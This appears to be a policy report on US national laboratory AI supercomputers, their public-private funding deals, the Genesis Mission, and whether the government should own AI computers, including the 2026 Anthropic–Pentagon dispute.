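Argonne's plans are the most ambitious for AI and the hardest to check. In the first of three phases, Oracle was to give researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected this access within about a week, according to FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer* (2025). The second phase would be Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the third would be Solstice, with 100,000.

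Construction for Equinox was to begin at once, with delivery in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of 2026. That date has passed, but neither the laboratory nor the companies appear to have announced that Equinox is finished. It may be partly installed, since laboratories often run a new machine privately for months before announcing it. Solstice never had a public delivery date.

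If Argonne gets Solstice at its full size, it will be far more powerful than every other machine described here. Nvidia rates its B200, a widely used Blackwell chip, at about 2.25 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. With 100,000 of these at 32 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations would take a little over two weeks. Utilisation would probably be lower across so many chips, but even at half that rate the run would take about a month. Argonne's engineers would also not have to adapt training software to Intel's chips.

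Both machines are meant to support experimental facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source, the laboratory's large X-ray machine, rather than to replace Aurora. Zhang reported the view of Michael Papka, of Argonne's computing facility, that they will help researchers find patterns in the data that nobody could detect by hand. Researchers who run simulations on Aurora would still need it or a similar machine, and none of the five machines announced for Argonne is meant for that work.

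### The weapons laboratories

Mission and Vision will be at Los Alamos. Mission will replace Crossroads, which HPE completed in 2022 and the laboratory uses for weapons calculations. Vision is for research in materials, nuclear science, energy and national security. It follows Venado, which runs OpenAI's models.

When Los Alamos announced the two machines in October 2025, it planned to have both in operation in 2027. By July 2026 the NNSA expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028, so at least one of them may have been delayed (NNSA, 2026). Both machines are to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs the new Vera CPU with Rubin GPUs. The NNSA wants the platform to handle simulation as well as AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The first server with a Vera CPU was to reach the laboratory in summer 2026 for testing.

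El Capitan has no officially announced replacement. WikiChip's *El Capitan (ATS-4)*, a volunteer-edited reference entry, lists a successor, ATS-6, for 2027–2028. (ATS stands for "advanced technology system", the NNSA's name for its series of large machines.) This date is hard to believe, because El Capitan began classified work only in 2025. Frontier will have served outside users for about six years when Discovery starts work in 2029, and the same interval would put El Capitan's successor at about 2031.

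### Who pays, and who gets the time

Only Lux uses the Department of Energy's new public-private partnership model, while Discovery is a traditional competitive purchase, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). News reports usually describe the two machines as a single $1 billion partnership with AMD. A department official told Reuters that under the partnership the government hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. The $1 billion is the public and private money for both machines together.

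For Lux, the public details are as follows.

AMD and the department are both investing, but neither has published its share. Laboratory spokespeople gave Zhang no financial figures for any of the nine machines.

The public descriptions do not make clear who owns the hardware. The official's account to Reuters suggests that the companies supply it and perhaps keep it. But OLCF calls Lux an addition to the department's infrastructure and operates it on the department's behalf, as it does Frontier. As Lockwood understands it, AMD will buy time on Lux from Oak Ridge at roughly the cost of providing it, which would make AMD's role closer to a customer's than an owner's.

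Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, equivalent to running 400 of its 500 or so nodes continuously. Half goes to the Genesis Mission, the presidential science programme described below. The other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of it for development and testing, and will offer some to other public or private organisations. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs, continuously. Ten such purchases would use up the paid half for a year.

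The Department of Energy has not described any competition to choose Lux's supplier. In the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented Lux as a "commonsense approach" to partnerships and mentioned a competitive process only for Discovery.

Oak Ridge bought Frontier very differently. Together with Argonne and Livermore, it asked companies for proposals in 2018, and in 2019 the department chose Cray, which HPE acquired later that year, with AMD supplying the chips. The contract, worth more than $600 million, was publicly funded. Most of the machine's time went to scientists who competed for it on merit, and no supplier had half of it set aside for sale.

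Frontier took about four years from contract to full opening, and Lux took 13 months from announcement to opening. The department credits the partnership model, which it expects to cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Frontier needed chips that AMD had not yet finished designing, whereas Lux's MI355X was already on sale, and Lux has about a twentieth as many nodes as Frontier. A conventional purchase of the same hardware might also have been quick.

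Argonne's deal is even less transparent. Solstice will use the partnership model, in which industry invests in the machine and brings its own uses for it, according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*. The share of computing time that Nvidia and Oracle will get does not appear to be public. That share matters because even a tenth of Solstice would be 10,000 GPUs.

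These arrangements have drawn surprisingly little public opposition. The main possible objection is about price. Without competing bids to compare or a published split of the costs, nobody outside the deal can judge whether half of Lux's time is a fair return for AMD's investment. The department justifies the arrangements on grounds of speed and has not publicly addressed whether they are good value.

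The nearest formal objection concerns software. In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Wright and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Raises National Security Concerns With NVIDIA's Acquisition of Critical Software* (2026). SchedMD develops Slurm, which many supercomputers use to manage their job queues. Warren worried that Nvidia could make competitors' hardware harder to install and support. Lux, which uses AMD chips, runs Slurm. The program is open source, so the laboratories could maintain their own version, but they would lose the help of the people who know it best. Neither department seems to have replied publicly.

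### The Genesis Mission and its money

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, about four weeks after the department announced Lux, Discovery and the other machines. The mission is meant to connect the national laboratories' computers, data and experimental facilities so that researchers can use them as one system, with AI doing part of the work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* lists Lux and Discovery among the core systems, along with a shared computing service called the American Science Cloud and laboratories that run experiments automatically.

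The Energy Department, under Wright, leads the programme. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science as of October 2026, has presented the programme's goals and awards. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced its largest sum of funding. Companies and universities take part through a consortium, which had more than 340 members by July 2026, as Burt reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026).

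Kratsios's figure, more than $5 billion in federal commitments, is easy to misread as a budget. A federal agency can spend only what Congress has appropriated, meaning approved by law for a purpose, and officials can announce a commitment before Congress has provided all the money. The sums connected with the programme and its machines differ widely in how firm they are:

| Sum | Purpose | How firm it is |
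|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Expanding the Genesis Mission | White House announcement, July 2026 |
| More than $1 billion | Lux and Discovery | Department announcement, public and private money combined |
| $159 million | 12 larger research projects | Awards to named teams, October 2026 |
| $60 million | Cloud computing and engineering help | Pledge by Microsoft |
| No figure from the laboratory | Mission and Vision | Dependent on future appropriations |

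Burt does not break down the $5 billion by year or agency, or separate new money from money agencies already had. It may include some of the other sums, so adding it to them could count the same money twice. Two-thirds of Microsoft's contribution is credits for its own cloud service, spread over three years.

The awards to research teams are much easier to trace. The department announced the first 278 projects in July 2026. In October it added 12 "Phase II" projects, for teams that had already shown results, and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The Phase II awards average about $13 million. A team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of the company's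 experimental fusion device to plan how to run it. Another, at the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size for training AI models. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

This kind of work needs many specialised models more than one very large general model, and the computing time available on Lux is consistent with that. If all 297 projects shared the Genesis Mission's half of Lux's time equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, equivalent to using one eight-GPU node for two-thirds of the year.

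## The argument for government-owned AI computers

The Lux and Solstice deals raise the question of what a government gains by owning an AI computer. Supporters of public machines often speak of "sovereign compute", meaning computing that a state controls. Control can mean four things: the state owns the machine, the machine is located in the country, the state decides who uses it, or the country makes its own chips.

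### Four meanings of sovereign compute

A computer can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| | State owns it? | On national soil? | State decides who uses it? | Home-made chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Yes | Yes | Yes | American design, made in Taiwan |
| Lux | Unclear | Yes | For about half of its time | American design, made in Taiwan |
| LineShine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chinese design |

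El Capitan falls short only on chips. Its chip supplier, AMD, is an American company, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes AMD's most advanced chips, so a blockade of Taiwan could delay the next American supercomputer regardless of who owned it.

Lux is harder to classify as public or private. On a March 2026 timeline, the Department of Energy (2026) labels it a "partnership with AMD", and Equinox and Solstice partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study with the research group Epoch AI, counts a private project as mixed if a government provides more than a quarter of the money. Outsiders cannot apply this rule to Lux because AMD and the department have not published their shares of the funding.

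LineShine does best on chips, but with some loss of AI performance. Its processors are Chinese designs, and it has no advanced AI chips, probably because US export controls still cover the tools for making them, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). This fits its ranking of first on HPL but only fourth on HPL-MxP.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their machines. He is probably right even in double precision (FP64). Colossus, the largest known AI machine in March 2025, had 200,000 Nvidia chips, each rated at about 67 teraflops in FP64. That gives a theoretical peak of about 13 exaflops, six times LineShine's HPL score, though Colossus's real score would be well below that. Addison Snell, head of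 the research firm Intersect360, was surprised that China had submitted LineShine and wanted recognition for it, but not by the machine's rank.

Whether a user needs control of a computer or mainly time on one depends on the job. A weapons laboratory has to control who uses its machine. A university chemist mostly needs computing time, and can rent it from a company. Pilz and colleagues point out that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it.

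### FASST and what replaced it

The Energy Department's most ambitious plan for public AI computers was FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), announced in May 2024 under President Biden. According to a page in Lockwood's notes, the department wanted to prepare the laboratories' scientific data for AI, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers, and let researchers, including its own 40,000 scientists, develop models with them. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) quotes a description of the goal as something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics".

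That July the department promised the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems, but it needed Congress to pay for them, as Dabbs reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024). Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had just introduced a bill to provide $2.4 billion a year for five years. Manchin argued that the country had to act before its adversaries did, according to Utility Dive. Congress did not pass the bill. FASST lapsed after Biden left office, and the Genesis Mission replaced it.

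Some of the work survived the change. AIP noticed that some of the Genesis Mission's awards came from programmes first opened in 2024. The 2025 tax law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the NNSA, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP. This initial funding was about a ninth of what the FASST bill would have provided in a single year. The law and other appropriations paid for awards of more than $320 million in December 2025, according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).

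For fiscal year 2027, President Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at the department. That would be half FASST's yearly sum, and part of it would go to quantum computing.

The shortage of public money probably helps explain the partnership deals. Under FASST, taxpayers would have bought the machines. Without that money, the department turned to companies that wanted computing time in return.

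### The case in four steps

Put in order, the case for government-owned AI computers rests on four claims:

1. The state needs AI work that companies will not do well enough by themselves.
2. That work needs machines under public control, because contracts with companies are not enough.
3. Public machines can be large enough to do it.
4. The national laboratories are the right places for them.

Anyone who rejects one of these claims has a reason to spend the money differently, so it is worth taking them separately.

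### Work that companies leave undone

Nuclear weapons are the easy case. No company has the warhead data, and the government would not want one to have it.

Checking company models for nuclear risks is a similar problem, because testers need classified knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in 2024 the NNSA was testing whether people could misuse Claude 3.5 Sonnet to develop weapons. Anthropic agrees about the need for classified knowledge, and Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, quotes its statement that such risks are "challenging for a private company acting alone".

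But these checks are less independent than they sound. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the 2024 pilot, and it developed the later screening tool together with the NNSA. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic offers the arrangement as a blueprint for other AI developers. The government's expertise was essential, but outsiders still have to rely on the two partners' account of the results.

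Open science is the most disputed part of the argument. Companies do a good deal of science when it brings them money or prestige, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. Livermore's protein predictions were meant to help build an open alternative to that model. A public laboratory can add a model that anyone may inspect and change, even when a company already has a good one.

Darío Gil said the Genesis Mission would define a "before and after" in how the country practises science and engineering, as AIP reported, and described supercomputers that run experiments by themselves and adjust them to the results. He may well be right, but this is an argument for using AI in science rather than for government-owned computers, since a laboratory could do much of this work on rented machines.

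### What the Anthropic dispute says about contracts

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far the government can rely on access to AI models under a contract. At the time, Claude was available throughout Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding, according to FedScoop. Anthropic was charging each federal agency $1 for a year of access.

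On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the NNSA told its teams to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology. Buntz reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

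So the laboratories did lose access for at least some of their work. The pause very probably affected Livermore, because the NNSA pays for most of its work. There seems to be no public statement on whether Livermore switched off its staff's accounts.

Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on 26 March, and her order took effect a week later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed agencies to change suppliers by lawful means. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judgment covered orders to stop using Claude at the Energy Department and seven other agencies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

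A parallel case in Washington, still pending when Lin ruled in August, had the opposite outcome. On 25 September the federal appeals court there voted two to one to uphold a Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). This designation rested on a different law from the one in Lin's case. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

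All this is weaker evidence for government-owned computers than it seems, because the order came from the President and a laboratory running Claude on its own supercomputer would also have had to stop.

Running a model on one's own system protects against a supplier switching it off. Evidence that the government did not rebut showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it was deployed on Pentagon systems, and could not see what users typed. By the summer the government's lawyers had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut a model down, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. But a customer can get protection from a shutdown without owning a supercomputer, through a contract that places a fixed copy of the model on an isolated system. Commercial cloud providers took part in deploying Claude for the Pentagon.

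In June, Anthropic disabled its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government put export controls on them (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). By 1 July, the Commerce Department had allowed Anthropic to restore them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). In between, parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, lost access to Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). These events would not have affected a laboratory running a model with downloadable weights on its own machine.

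Defenders of contracts can point to how the Pentagon coped. It had signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers. He also said that OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption, though he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in saying so.

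Switching works when another model can do the same job, as when a programmer at Idaho uses Gemini instead of Claude. But a weapons expert who needs to know what Claude might reveal about bomb design has to test Claude itself. A bigger government computer would not help, because Anthropic owns the model. A legal right to test it would help more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in February, when he warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

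Government-owned computers would matter most if the government trained its own AI models on them. It could then decide how to use those models without negotiating with any company, but it would need a very large computer to train them.

### How large a public machine can be

In March 2025 companies owned about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Pilz and colleagues could identify, up from less than 40 per cent in 2019. Governments and universities owned about 15 per cent. The true public share was probably lower, because the study covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

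El Capitan was the largest known public machine, with 22 per cent of the 16-bit speed of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. The gap was growing, because since 2019 the fastest company machines had become 2.7 times as fast each year and the fastest public ones 1.9 times as fast.

The last row of the table extrapolates the companies' growth rate to December 2026 and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The times assume that every machine achieves the 32 per cent utilisation that Oak Ridge reached in its trillion-parameter test, which is optimistic for the largest ones.

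| Machine | Theoretical 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 15 | About 8 months |
| El Capitan | 44 | 12 weeks |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200 | 18 days |
| Solstice, as planned | 225 | 16 days |
| Largest company machine, December 2026 (projected) | About 1,100 | 3 days |

On these figures, El Capitan has fallen to about 4 per cent of the speed of the largest company machine. At full size, Solstice would be slightly faster than Colossus was in early 2025 and about a fifth as fast as the largest company machine is now.

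Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. If that still holds, a public machine with a tenth of the leader's speed could still handle the largest runs. El Capitan had that much speed in March 2025 but probably does not today. Solstice would have it if it opened now, but at the same growth rate its share would drop to 7 per cent within a year. It has no delivery date.

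The tenfold margin leaves out the experiments that researchers run before the final training run. A laboratory with just enough computing power for the final run would have to get its design right with almost no testing. However, most public work needs much less than a record-sized model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. El Capitan could in theory perform 10^26 operations in 12 weeks, if weapons designers did not use it during that time.

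Money is the harder limit. The hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion, while the Energy Department's Office of Science has a total yearly budget of around $8 billion. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion if the trend continues. No plausible version of FASST or the Genesis Mission comes near that. The government also has to compete for parts. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low number of new machines on the November TOP500 list to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

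Daniel Reed, Dennis Gannon and Jack Dongarra, leading figures in scientific computing, accepted in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) that cloud and smartphone companies now dominate the industry. They called for partnerships with those companies, more custom hardware and large prototypes. Solstice, which has Oracle as a partner, follows their advice on partnerships. It also weakens the claim to public control, since the companies will use the machine for their own purposes.

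### Whether the laboratories should host them

The national laboratories have run some of the world's largest computers for decades. They also have secure buildings, staff with clearances and large collections of scientific data. There is no serious alternative to these laboratories for weapons work.

The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on several agencies' machines and on commercial clouds for open science. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force that designed it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. A university group that wants 50 GPUs for a month would be better served by this resource than by INCITE, which expects applicants to use a large part of a huge machine. The Genesis Mission is also expanding beyond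 the laboratories, and more than 15 federal agencies are due to contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The laboratories also have a limited record with large language models. The largest model that anyone is known to have finished training on the exascale machines had about 7 billion parameters. Supporters can fairly reply that the teams had few nodes and unfamiliar chips, and that engineers only learn to train large models by training them. That is a good reason to give the laboratories time on Lux, but a weaker reason to build them a machine the size of Solstice before they have shown what they can do with a smaller one.

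Testing company models raises a different problem because the laboratories answer to the federal government. They do not sell AI models, so they have less reason than an AI company to play down a danger. But their parent department does business with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle, and in 2026 it acted against Anthropic within days of a presidential order that a judge later found to be retaliation. A laboratory that reported on Claude's safety that March would have had trouble convincing people that politics had not influenced its findings. Moving the work to another federal agency would not solve this, since the order went to all of them. Testers would need legal protection from political interference and the freedom to publish unclassified findings.
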